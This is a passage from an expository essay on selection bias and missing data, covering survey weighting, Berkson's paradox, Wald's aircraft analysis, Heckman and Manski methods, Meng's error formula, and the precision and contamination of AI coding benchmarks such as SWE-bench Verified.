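Weighted estimates also become imprecise when some people have a very small chance of entering the sample. Suppose only 2% of light users reply, which gives ten replies that each count as 50 users. By a standard approximation, a weighted sample is as precise as an equally weighted one whose size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With a 20% reply rate, the 400 replies are as precise as about 300 equally weighted ones. With a 2% rate, the 310 replies are only as precise as about 39, because ten people carry half the total weight.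 Analysts often cap extreme weights to reduce this variation, but the cap brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

### Carrying a result to another population

The same arithmetic can convert a result for one population into an estimate for another. Suppose a model passes 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. On a benchmark with 80% short tasks, it scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. A company whose work is 30% short tasks and 70% long ones should expect the same model to pass 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%.

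Changing the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. A rival system that passes 75% of short tasks and 60% of long ones scores 72% on the benchmark, six points behind. On the company's work it would score 64.5%, more than 16 points ahead. A buyer who has the results by task length can discover this with simple arithmetic, but the two totals alone aren't enough.

The calculation assumes that the pass rate for each kind of task is the same in both settings. If "long" means an hour on the benchmark and a week at the company, the 30% doesn't carry over. The company also has to know its own mix of tasks, and the benchmark has to include some of each kind.

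Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out general conditions for carrying over a causal result, such as the effect of a treatment in a randomised trial. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks each variable whose causes may work differently in the new setting. She then looks for a set of recorded variables, Z, that accounts for those differences. Once she knows Z and the treatment, the setting must tell her nothing more about the outcome. In the language of the diagram, Z has to block every path from the marks to the outcome after she deletes the arrows that lead into the treatment. If the treatment doesn't affect Z, the result in the new setting is:

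P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment, and the star marks the new setting. The analyst takes the result for each value of Z from the old setting and how common each value is from the new one, as in the task-length example.

The diagram matters because not every difference between two populations requires a correction. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York. If New Yorkers are older and age changes the effect, the researchers should reweight by age. The cities might instead differ in their residents' language skills. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by language skill could introduce an error. But if the difference in skill reflects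 a difference in age, the result needs to be corrected. The figures on language skill look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

### Associations that selection creates

Selection can also create a relationship between two traits that are unrelated in the population. Suppose there are 1,000 AI models, of which 20% are accurate and 20% are cheap, and the two traits are independent. Then 40 models are both, 160 are only accurate, 160 are only cheap, and 640 are neither. A review site lists only models with at least one of these traits. Of the 200 cheap models listed, 40 are accurate, or 20%. The other 160 listed models are all accurate, since they would not be on the list otherwise. A reader of the site would conclude that cheap models tend to be less accurate.

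This is Berkson's paradox, named after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), he examined the use of hospital patients to study whether two diseases are associated, with gallbladder inflammation and diabetes as his example. Either disease can bring a person to hospital, so someone with both is more likely to be there. The diseases can therefore be associated among patients even when they aren't in the population. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives a simpler case. Among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, those without an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have come for some other reason.

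A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Restricting the data to certain values of a collider, such as "attended the clinic", can create an association between its causes. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* warns that this problem affected many studies of the pandemic, because both a supposed risk factor and the disease could influence who was included in the data. Suppose, for example, that tests went mainly to health workers and to people with severe symptoms. Among those tested, health workers would seem to have milder disease than others, even if their work had no effect on severity.

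*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* recounts that epidemiologists traditionally treated selection as a problem of generalising from a sample to other people. Collider bias is worse because, as Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) stress in *Collider stratification bias II*, the resulting estimates describe no causal relationship in any population, including the one that supplied the data. The pattern in the review site's list does describe the models on it, so a customer who has to choose from the list can use it. But it doesn't show that a developer can make her model more accurate by raising her price.

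Weighting can't correct the list. The 640 models with neither merit had no chance of appearing on it, so there is no overlap. The developer would need a source that also covers models nobody recommends.

### Wald's aircraft

The most popular story about selection concerns Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the usual telling, American officers plan to add armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines, which have few holes, because planes with damaged engines didn't come back. People use the story to explain survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted.

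Wald's memoranda, which the US Center for Naval Analyses published in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, are much more technical. They contain no advice about where to put armour, as the mathematician Bill Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, and the group generally left such decisions to the military. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web design conferences, who put invented dots on the outline of an arbitrary aircraft around 2005.

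The core of the story does have support. In a postscript, Casselman withdraws some of his scepticism and quotes W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts hit most often on returning planes, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part really was.

One of Wald's hypothetical examples shows how the methods work. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, and that the numbers are large enough to ignore sampling error. The 68 planes that returned with one hit are then a share q of all those hit once, and the 29 with two hits are a share q² of all those hit twice. Since 160 planes were hit in total:

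68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. This is inverse probability weighting, although Wald had to estimate the probability of survival from the same data. He could do this because he knew how many planes had set out.

He then looks at where the hits were. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's area but received only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If bullets strike all areas evenly, the chance of surviving a hit to an engine is (0.193/0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61.

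| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The popular version leaves out the assumption about where bullets strike. Wald proves that where hits fall and how deadly they are can't both be worked out from damage to returning planes alone. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. Either the enemy never hits the second area, or every hit there is fatal. The company with the survey had the same problem because it saw only the product of satisfaction and willingness to reply. Wald's remedy was to find the spread of hits from outside information. Analysts could calculate it from the known dispersion of the enemy's guns, or fire dummy bullets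 at a plane and record where they struck. Without such information, a lack of holes in the engines of returning planes doesn't justify armouring them.

### Modelling the selection process

When selection depends on the missing values, an analyst can still correct for it if she can write down the term g. Astronomers sometimes can, because they set the selection rule. *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects*, course notes from KIPAC, an astrophysics institute at Stanford University, describes a survey of galaxy clusters. The survey detects a cluster only if its richness, roughly the number of red galaxies in it, exceeds a threshold. Richer clusters tend to be heavier, and the astronomers want to know how closely richness and mass are related. Among light clusters, only those unusually rich for their mass cross the threshold, so a line fitted to the detected clusters overestimates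 richness at low masses.

Because the astronomers don't know how many clusters they missed, they model the whole population first and then apply the detection rule to it. Their model has to predict the number of detections as well as their positions. A line that is too high at the low-mass end would imply far more detections there than the survey made, so fitting the count lowers the estimate. The method needs good prior information about how many clusters of each mass exist. By contrast, the astronomers can ignore clusters outside the surveyed part of the sky, since a cluster's location in the sky is unrelated to its mass or richness. For less clear cases, KIPAC suggests simulating data with the suspected selection, analysing them as if there were none, and checking whether the error is large enough to matter.

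Economists usually have to estimate the selection rule. In the 1970s James Heckman developed a correction for problems such as studying what women could earn when only women with jobs have recorded wages. A woman may be more likely to take a job if it pays well, so the missing wages probably differ from the recorded ones. Heckman uses two equations:

Outcome: y = xβ + ε

Selection: the case enters the data if zγ + u > 0

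Here x and z are recorded characteristics, and ε and u stand for everything else that affects the outcome and selection, respectively. If ε and u are correlated, the data are missing not at random. Heckman assumes that they are jointly normal, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average outcome among recorded cases is then xβ + ρσλ, where ρ is their correlation, σ is the standard deviation of ε, and λ is a known function of zγ that is larger when a case is less likely to be recorded.

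To correct for selection, the analyst first estimates each case's chance of entering the sample, which requires knowing z for the missing cases too, and uses it to calculate λ. She then adds λ to the outcome equation as another variable. Its coefficient estimates ρσ, and subtracting the λ term from the fitted equation leaves an estimate for the whole population.

For example, suppose a company asks users to rate its product out of ten and offers a randomly chosen half of them a gift for replying. Without the gift, 30% reply and their average rating is 7.2. With it, 60% reply and the average is 6.7. The normal distribution gives λ = 1.16 for a 30% reply rate and 0.64 for a 60% rate. With the gift, the average is 0.5 lower and λ is 0.515 lower, so ρσ is about 0.97. The estimate for all users is 6.7 − 0.97 × 0.64, or about 6.1.

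The gift makes this possible because it changes who replies and is assumed not to change how anyone rates the product. If users grateful for the gift give higher ratings, the correction is wrong. Without such a variable, the method depends entirely on the shape of the normal distribution. λ is nearly a straight line over much of its range, so the analyst can hardly distinguish it from the effects of x, and her estimates become unstable.

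Even with the gift, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of normality. The 30% of users who would reply anyway give an average rating of 7.2. If the gift only adds replies, the 30% who reply because of it must average 6.2. The other 40% don't reply in either case. An overall average of 6.1 implies that they would give about 5.1, a number that comes from continuing the trend along a normal curve. The survey data fit equally well with an overall average of 6.5, if these users resemble those who replied because of the gift, or 5.2, if they would give the product a 3.

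## How large the error can be when selection is not understood

The estimates for the product rating ranged from 5.2 to 6.5, depending on what the analyst assumed about users who never reply. If she doesn't understand the selection process, she can't tell from the data which figure to believe, but she can still work out how wrong her estimate might be. She can calculate the error that a given amount of selection would cause, or find every answer that the missing cases allow.

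### A formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the error of a sample average from three quantities. Take a population of N cases, each with a value X, and let R be 1 for a case that enters the data and 0 for one that doesn't. The average of R over the whole population is then f, the share of cases in the data. Multiplying X by R turns every unrecorded value into zero, so the sample mean is the population average of RX divided by f. Subtracting the population mean gives:

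Error = [average of RX − (average of R) × (average of X)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and X, which equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. X has standard deviation σ. R, which is 1 for a share f of cases and 0 for the rest, has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves:

Error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The correlation ρ is positive if cases with high values enter the data more often than others, and negative if they enter it less often. The middle term depends only on the share of the population in the data, and it is zero when the data include the whole population. σ measures how much the cases differ, and if they were all the same, a single case would be enough.

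In company A's satisfaction survey, 400 of 1,000 users replied. Of those who replied, 70% were satisfied, compared with 60% of all users. Here ρ is 0.167, the middle term is 1.225 and σ is 0.49. Their product is 0.10, which is the error of 10 percentage points.

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of the error, so it holds however the sample was drawn and however the values are distributed. It does assume that the recorded values are accurate. A voter who misreports her preference, or a grader that marks correct answers wrong, adds an error that the formula leaves out.

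Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√(N − 1). The population size then cancels out of the formula, leaving the usual sampling error. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for any size of pot if the cook has stirred it well. But when people decide for themselves whether to enter the data, ρ need not shrink as the population grows, so the population size may not cancel. The error is then √(N − 1) × ρ times the typical error of a random sample of the same size. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

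Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would be about as accurate as the data:

Effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

### When 2.3 million voters are worth 400

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls in the final weeks together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Meng's *Big Data and Small Surveys* compares this to 2,300 separate surveys of 1,000 people each.

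To estimate ρ, he needed a survey whose error he could measure afterwards. He used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, and compared its unweighted answers with the election results in each state and Washington DC. For support for Hillary Clinton, ρ was close to zero on average. For support for Donald Trump it was about −0.005, so Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With ρ at −0.005 and f at 1%, the effective sample size is f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = 1/99 × 40,000, or about 404.

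A correlation as small as −0.005 can produce an error of 2.5 points. In an evenly divided electorate, it means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else report a preference, so his share of the reports is 47.5% instead of 50%. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million reports as a random sample would give a margin of error of about 0.06 points.

The example of 2.3 million reports is a thought experiment, since Meng took ρ from one survey and applied it to all the polls combined. The state results are firmer evidence. If ρ is about the same everywhere, the conventional 95% interval should miss by more in states with more voters. This happened with Trump's share, where the interval contained the true result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, which all had small turnouts. Clinton's results showed no clear trend with turnout.

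Weighting the answers might have reduced ρ, and halving ρ would quadruple the effective sample size. But Meng thinks it unlikely that estimated weights could reduce ρ to the level that random sampling achieves, which is below 0.0001 for the 2016 electorate.

A large self-selected dataset can still be the better choice if it covers most of the population. Meng compares administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey that contacts a random 1% and has a 60% response rate. The records give the more accurate average unless their ρ is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If the records cover only half of the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times. A dataset's size should be judged as a share of the population, because two million cases could be most of a small country or a tiny part of a large one.

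### Rare behaviour in a large log

Suppose a company has a log of 1 million of the 100 million conversations people had with its AI model, and wants to know how often the model behaves in a certain way. If ρ for that behaviour is 0.005, the effective sample size is again about 400, since f is still 1%.

If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of all conversations, σ is √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.0316. The error is then 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.0316, or about 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate. The rate in the log is therefore about 0.26%, with a usual 95% interval of about 0.25% to 0.27%. An analyst could not tell from this interval that the true rate is less than half as high. A random sample of 400 conversations would not have helped much either, because about two in three such samples would contain no example of the behaviour.

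The same ρ can correspond to very different amounts of selection. If a behaviour occurs in half of all conversations, a ρ of 0.005 means that conversations with it are about 1.1 times as likely as others to enter the log. For the behaviour with a rate of 0.1%, the same ρ means they are about 2.6 times as likely. An analyst therefore can't assume that a value of ρ taken from an election implies equally weak selection for a rare event.

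Some values of ρ are also impossible. If ρ were −0.005 for the rare behaviour, the formula would put the rate in the log below zero. The lowest possible ρ is about −0.0032, which occurs when no conversation with the behaviour enters the log. The highest is about 0.31, which occurs when all 100,000 conversations with the behaviour enter the log and make up 10% of it. For a behaviour that occurs in half of all conversations, the limits are −0.10 and 0.10. Anyone trying out values of ρ therefore has to check that they are possible for the rate in question.

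### Assuming nothing about the missing cases

The analyst can't estimate ρ from the log alone, because R is 1 for every conversation in it. Meng could estimate it only because an election eventually reveals the true result. When no such result is available, the analyst can calculate the range of answers that the missing cases allow.

The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989. For an outcome that is either yes or no, the share of yes in the population is:

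(share among recorded cases × f) + (share among missing cases × (1 − f))

The data supply everything except the share of missing cases that have the outcome, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible answer and setting it to 1 gives the highest. These two answers are Manski's worst-case bounds. The distance between them is 1 − f, the share of all cases that are missing, and collecting more cases of the same kind does not change it.

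Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range rather than a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts this with the traditional view that researchers can learn either a quantity's exact value or nothing useful about it.

The bounds can be informative when few cases are missing, as an example from AI evaluation shows. In 2025, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 items in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using only those it had validated on its own systems. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* quotes "infrastructure challenges" as the reason for leaving out the other 23.

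OpenAI averaged its scores over four attempts at each item, but for simplicity, suppose a model attempts each of the 477 items once and passes 334, or 70.0%. Its score on the full benchmark would be 66.8% (334/500) if it failed all 23 missing items and 71.4% (357/500) if it passed them all. The score on all 500 must lie in this range of 4.6 points, whatever the reason for leaving the items out.

This range covers only the error from missing items and is calculated as if every recorded pass or failure were correct. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives reason to doubt that, based on an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems.

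### What each assumption adds

An evaluator who knows something about the missing items can narrow the range.

| Assumption about the 23 missing items | Passes among them | Score on all 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 23 | 66.8% to 71.4% |
| The pass rate is no higher than on the other items | 0 to 16 | 66.8% to 70.0% |
| The pass rate is within 20 points of the rate on the other items | 12 to 20 | 69.2% to 70.8% |
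| Both of these limits hold | 12 to 16 | 69.2% to 70.0% |
| The pass rate is the same as on the other items | 16 | 70.0% |

An evaluator who reports 70.0% as the score on the whole benchmark makes the assumption in the last row. That assumption makes little difference here, but the example illustrates Manski's law of decreasing credibility, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) states as "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Every row requires the reader to believe at least as much as the first, and the last row requires her to believe one exact number. Readers who disagree about the missing items can all accept the first row.

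The law doesn't establish which assumptions are believable, so an evaluator needs outside information, and some is available for this benchmark. Epoch AI's web page *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation leaves 16 items out of its own tests because they don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because they need network access. In the worst case this could change a score by 3.2 points. But in an earlier set of runs on the full benchmark, models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, and leaving out all 16 would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Since these items were left out for technical reasons and models can solve many of them, it seems unlikely that a model would fail nearly all of them. However, OpenAI's 23 items may not include the same 16, so this evidence supports the middle rows of the table better than the last one.

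When most cases are missing, an estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about them. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a summer 2024 poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who chose either Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. Without such assumptions, his share among all voters could be anything from 0.7% to 99.4%.

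For each set of assumptions, Dominitz and Manski report one estimate and a "total margin of error", which is the square root of the largest average squared error that the assumptions permit. It includes both sampling error and bias. Where they allow for bias, their estimate is the midpoint of the range, because this minimises the largest possible error.

| Assumption about people who didn't respond | Estimated share for Trump | Total margin of error |
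|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | 1.3 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% | 5.1 points |

Weighting the answers by age or education, as pollsters usually do, would not narrow the range in the second row, because it relies on an assumption about the non-respondents within each group. Rubin argued in 1977 that it becomes more plausible to assume data are missing at random as investigators record more background variables. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, repeat Manski's answer that there is no general reason to believe this. Outcomes can be missing at random given one set of characteristics but not given a longer set. Dominitz and Manski worry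 that machine learning researchers, who often have hundreds of variables for each case, will treat that number as enough to justify the assumption.

Some assumptions link several datasets instead of limiting the missing values directly. In one of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records limit their patients' chance of survival to 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, which means between 50% and 60%. The 40% to 70% range is the narrowest, yet it sets neither limit. If the three ranges had no value in common, the assumption of equal survival would be false.

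### How strong selection would have to be

Often a reader needs to know only whether a particular conclusion is true, such as that one model beats another, and not the exact value of a quantity. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong selection would have to be to overturn that conclusion.

Suppose a rival model scored 69.0% on all 500 items, which is 345 passes. The model that passed 334 of 477 falls behind only if it would pass ten or fewer of the missing 23, a rate of at most 43%, compared with 70% on the other items. If the missing items were randomly drawn from items like the rest, the chance of so few passes would be below 1%. A reader would therefore need a reason to think the missing items are much harder for this model before doubting the ranking on this benchmark. If the rival had scored 72%, the missing items could not change the ranking, since the first model would reach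 only 71.4% even if it passed all 23.

The poll is far more fragile. Trump's lead over Biden disappears if his support among non-respondents is about 4.5 points lower than the 54.4% among respondents. Whether a gap that large is likely depends on voters' behaviour and can't be determined from the poll.

The worst-case bounds for the log of conversations run from nearly 0% to 99%, but a sensitivity analysis can still be informative. The behaviour appears in 0.26% of the logged conversations. Suppose the company wants to claim that the true rate is below 1%. This claim is false only if conversations with the behaviour are at most about a quarter as likely as others to enter the log. Such a large difference is very hard to believe if the company keeps a random 1% of all conversations and users can't delete them, but it is quite possible if users must agree to share each conversation and would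 find the behaviour embarrassing.

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst can begin with no assumptions and add them until the conclusion follows, or begin with strong assumptions and relax them until it no longer does. Dominitz and Manski recommend that researchers do one of these and report what they find. Either way, the calculation shows only how much selection there could be before the conclusion fails, so the reader still has to judge how much there was.

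### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

In 1954, long before Manski's work, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys, but Cochran later wrote that the resulting values were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) criticizes worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect for the same reason. These bounds are half as wide as the range possible before seeing the data, but they often include zero, in which case they can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

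Manski replies that researchers should accept weak conclusions when the data and credible assumptions support nothing stronger. A wide range is then an accurate description of what they know, and reporting a single figure instead hides that it comes mostly from an assumption. He calls this "incredible certitude" and blames it on other scientists rewarding strong findings and the public wanting simple answers. He adds that people who make only weak assumptions can still make decisions, for example by choosing the action whose worst possible shortfall, compared with the best action available, is smallest.

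This reply is convincing as an account of what can be learned from the data alone. The poll's range of 0.7% to 99.4% shows that the conventional estimate depends almost entirely on assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents, which readers cannot see from the usual margin of 2.5 points. The bounds are also not always wide, as the 477 items show.

The widest bounds are still not a sensible guide to action, because they don't distinguish likely possibilities from unlikely ones. Nobody believes, for example, that all of the voters who didn't respond support the same candidate, and someone who has to act on the poll should use that kind of knowledge. This is the argument for modelling selection with an informed prior, a probability distribution over how strong selection is likely to be, based on evidence from elsewhere.

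Meng suggests building such a prior from the values of ρ in past elections. He argues that ρ should be more stable across similar studies than the error, because ρ doesn't depend on sample size or on how much people differ. Analysts could also let ρ vary between groups of states, or relate it to the characteristics of voters. He would prefer that they measure ρ directly where possible, by following up with people who didn't respond.

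The analyst with the conversation log could do the same. Suppose audits of similar logs lead her to expect that conversations with the behaviour are twice as likely as others to be in the log, with a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 1 and 4. Her estimate of the true rate is then about 0.13%, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.26%. This is much more useful than a range from nearly 0% to 99%, and unlike the usual interval around 0.26%, it accounts for selection.

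The danger is that the prior determines the answer and the data can't correct it. If the analyst logs another 9 million conversations in the same way, her interval will hardly narrow, because nearly all of its width comes from her uncertainty about the ratio. A colleague who believes the behaviour is less likely than average to enter the log will get a rate above 0.26% from the same data, and neither can use the log to refute the other. Dominitz and Manski object to subjective priors about non-respondents for this reason. They think researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one, so a precise prior is another form of incredible certitude.

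In practice the two approaches disagree less than they seem to. Dominitz and Manski also need evidence to justify their limits on how far non-respondents can differ, and they would look for it where Meng does, in election results and follow-up studies of non-respondents. They warn that past errors are a guide only if the conditions that produced them persist, and Meng attaches a similar condition to his forecasts. If the audits justify only a ratio between 1 and 4, Manski's method also gives a range from 0.06% to 0.26%. The prior adds a claim about which values in that range are most likely. An analyst with many comparable audits can defend that claim, but one with two or three would do better to report the range.

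Both methods benefit most from examining some of the missing cases, such as a random sample of the unlogged conversations. Missing benchmark items can be simpler to deal with, because evaluators may be able to fix and run them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, but for later models it fixed the other 11 and ran all 500.

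## From a benchmark score to performance on more tasks of the same kind

Running a model on all 500 items gives its score on the full benchmark, but most people who read the score want to know how the model would do on other tasks. The smallest extrapolation is to new tasks of the same kind, such as other issues from the same Python projects.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this a generalization inference and describe it with two quantities. The empirical error is the model's average error on the test data:

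R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of items, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its correct answer. The scoring rule ℓ might give 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a model that passes 80% of items has an empirical error of 0.2. The expected error is the average over the whole distribution from which the items came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

This is the estimand. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would take an unlimited supply of new items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the empirical error as an estimate of it:

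- **Independence from the model:** the test data had no influence on the model, so its developer didn't train it on them, for example.
- **Independent items from one distribution:** each item is a separate random draw from the same source.
- **Enough items:** the sample is large enough for its average to be close to the expected error.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a developer has used earlier test scores to adjust a model, the test may still be informative, but it can take many more items to reach the same precision. The number of items needed also depends on the size of the difference being measured, since it takes far fewer to distinguish 80% from 40% than 80% from 78%.

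### How precise a score is

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore 76.5% to 83.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error beside every score.

This calculation treats every item as an independent draw. But in some benchmarks, several questions are about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for shared passages. If items come in groups of m and the results within a group have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With 50 groups of ten items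 and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the 80% score would rise from 1.8 to 3.0 points.

The items in SWE-bench Verified are related too. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five projects. This needs no correction if the estimand is the pass rate on other issues from the same 12 projects in the same proportions. But if the estimand covers Python projects in general, the benchmark is a sample of only 12 projects. Because Django has nearly half the weight, the approximation used earlier for weighted surveys makes these 12 equivalent to fewer than five equally represented projects.

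Scores also vary because language models choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on all 500 items, each with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Pairs of runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

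One of these agents, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with one of the scaffolds. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run of 500 items. The agent's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the variance. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points, but more runs can't bring it much below 1.5, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of items. An analyst who counted the ten runs as 5,000 separate items would understate the standard error as 0.7 points.

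Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable next word, but rounding and the way hardware divides up the work still cause differences between runs. The setting can also change what the evaluator is measuring. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score if both attempted the same items, because models tend to fail the same ones. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 77% on the same 500 items. If an analyst treats the scores as unrelated, their difference has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the analyst instead accounts for a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results on individual items, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. The 95% margin of error is then 3.6 points, so the three-point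 lead could still be due to chance.

An analyst needs each model's result on each item to make the paired comparison, but developers often publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing item-level results should be the norm, partly because analysts can't find flawed or contaminated items from totals alone.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

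The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that programmers had already resolved. Each comes with the fix that the project adopted and the tests written for that fix. The model sees the issue and the code, but not the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company made a more reliable version of SWE-bench. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen items. Three developers judged each item, and OpenAI removed it if any of them reported a severe problem. They flagged 38.3% of items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the items overall, leaving roughly 540. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the remaining items that would take a developer more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500.

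A score on the 500 items can therefore generalize only to issues that would pass the same screening, not to GitHub issues in general or even to the rest of SWE-bench. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. OpenAI found that pass rates rose within each level of difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible items rather than just shifting the mix toward easier ones. But Brand and Denain point out that it also removed vaguely described issues that a programmer with more context could have solved. About 90% of the remaining items would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and 87% are bug fixes.

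The age of the tasks can also make a benchmark score a poor guide to performance on new ones. Half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, so new issues may differ from them, even in the same projects.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 items that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any problem they reported.

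The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue description, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One item came from a fix for three separate faults but described only one of them, and models often repaired that fault and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

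OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item, for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away too much. For some items, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than an item's ID number.

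This shows that the test data were not independent of any of the three models, but not how much contamination raised their scores. OpenAI published a few of the strongest examples and did not report how many items were contaminated. If a model had memorised a fifth of the items and passed all of those, a score of 80% would mean a pass rate of 75% on the rest. If it had memorised two fifths, the pass rate on the rest would be 67%.

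Other evidence suggests the effect can be large. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two older programming benchmarks in which models did much better on the items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. But familiar items may also be easier for other reasons, so the gap does not measure memorisation alone.

### From 138 audited items to all 500

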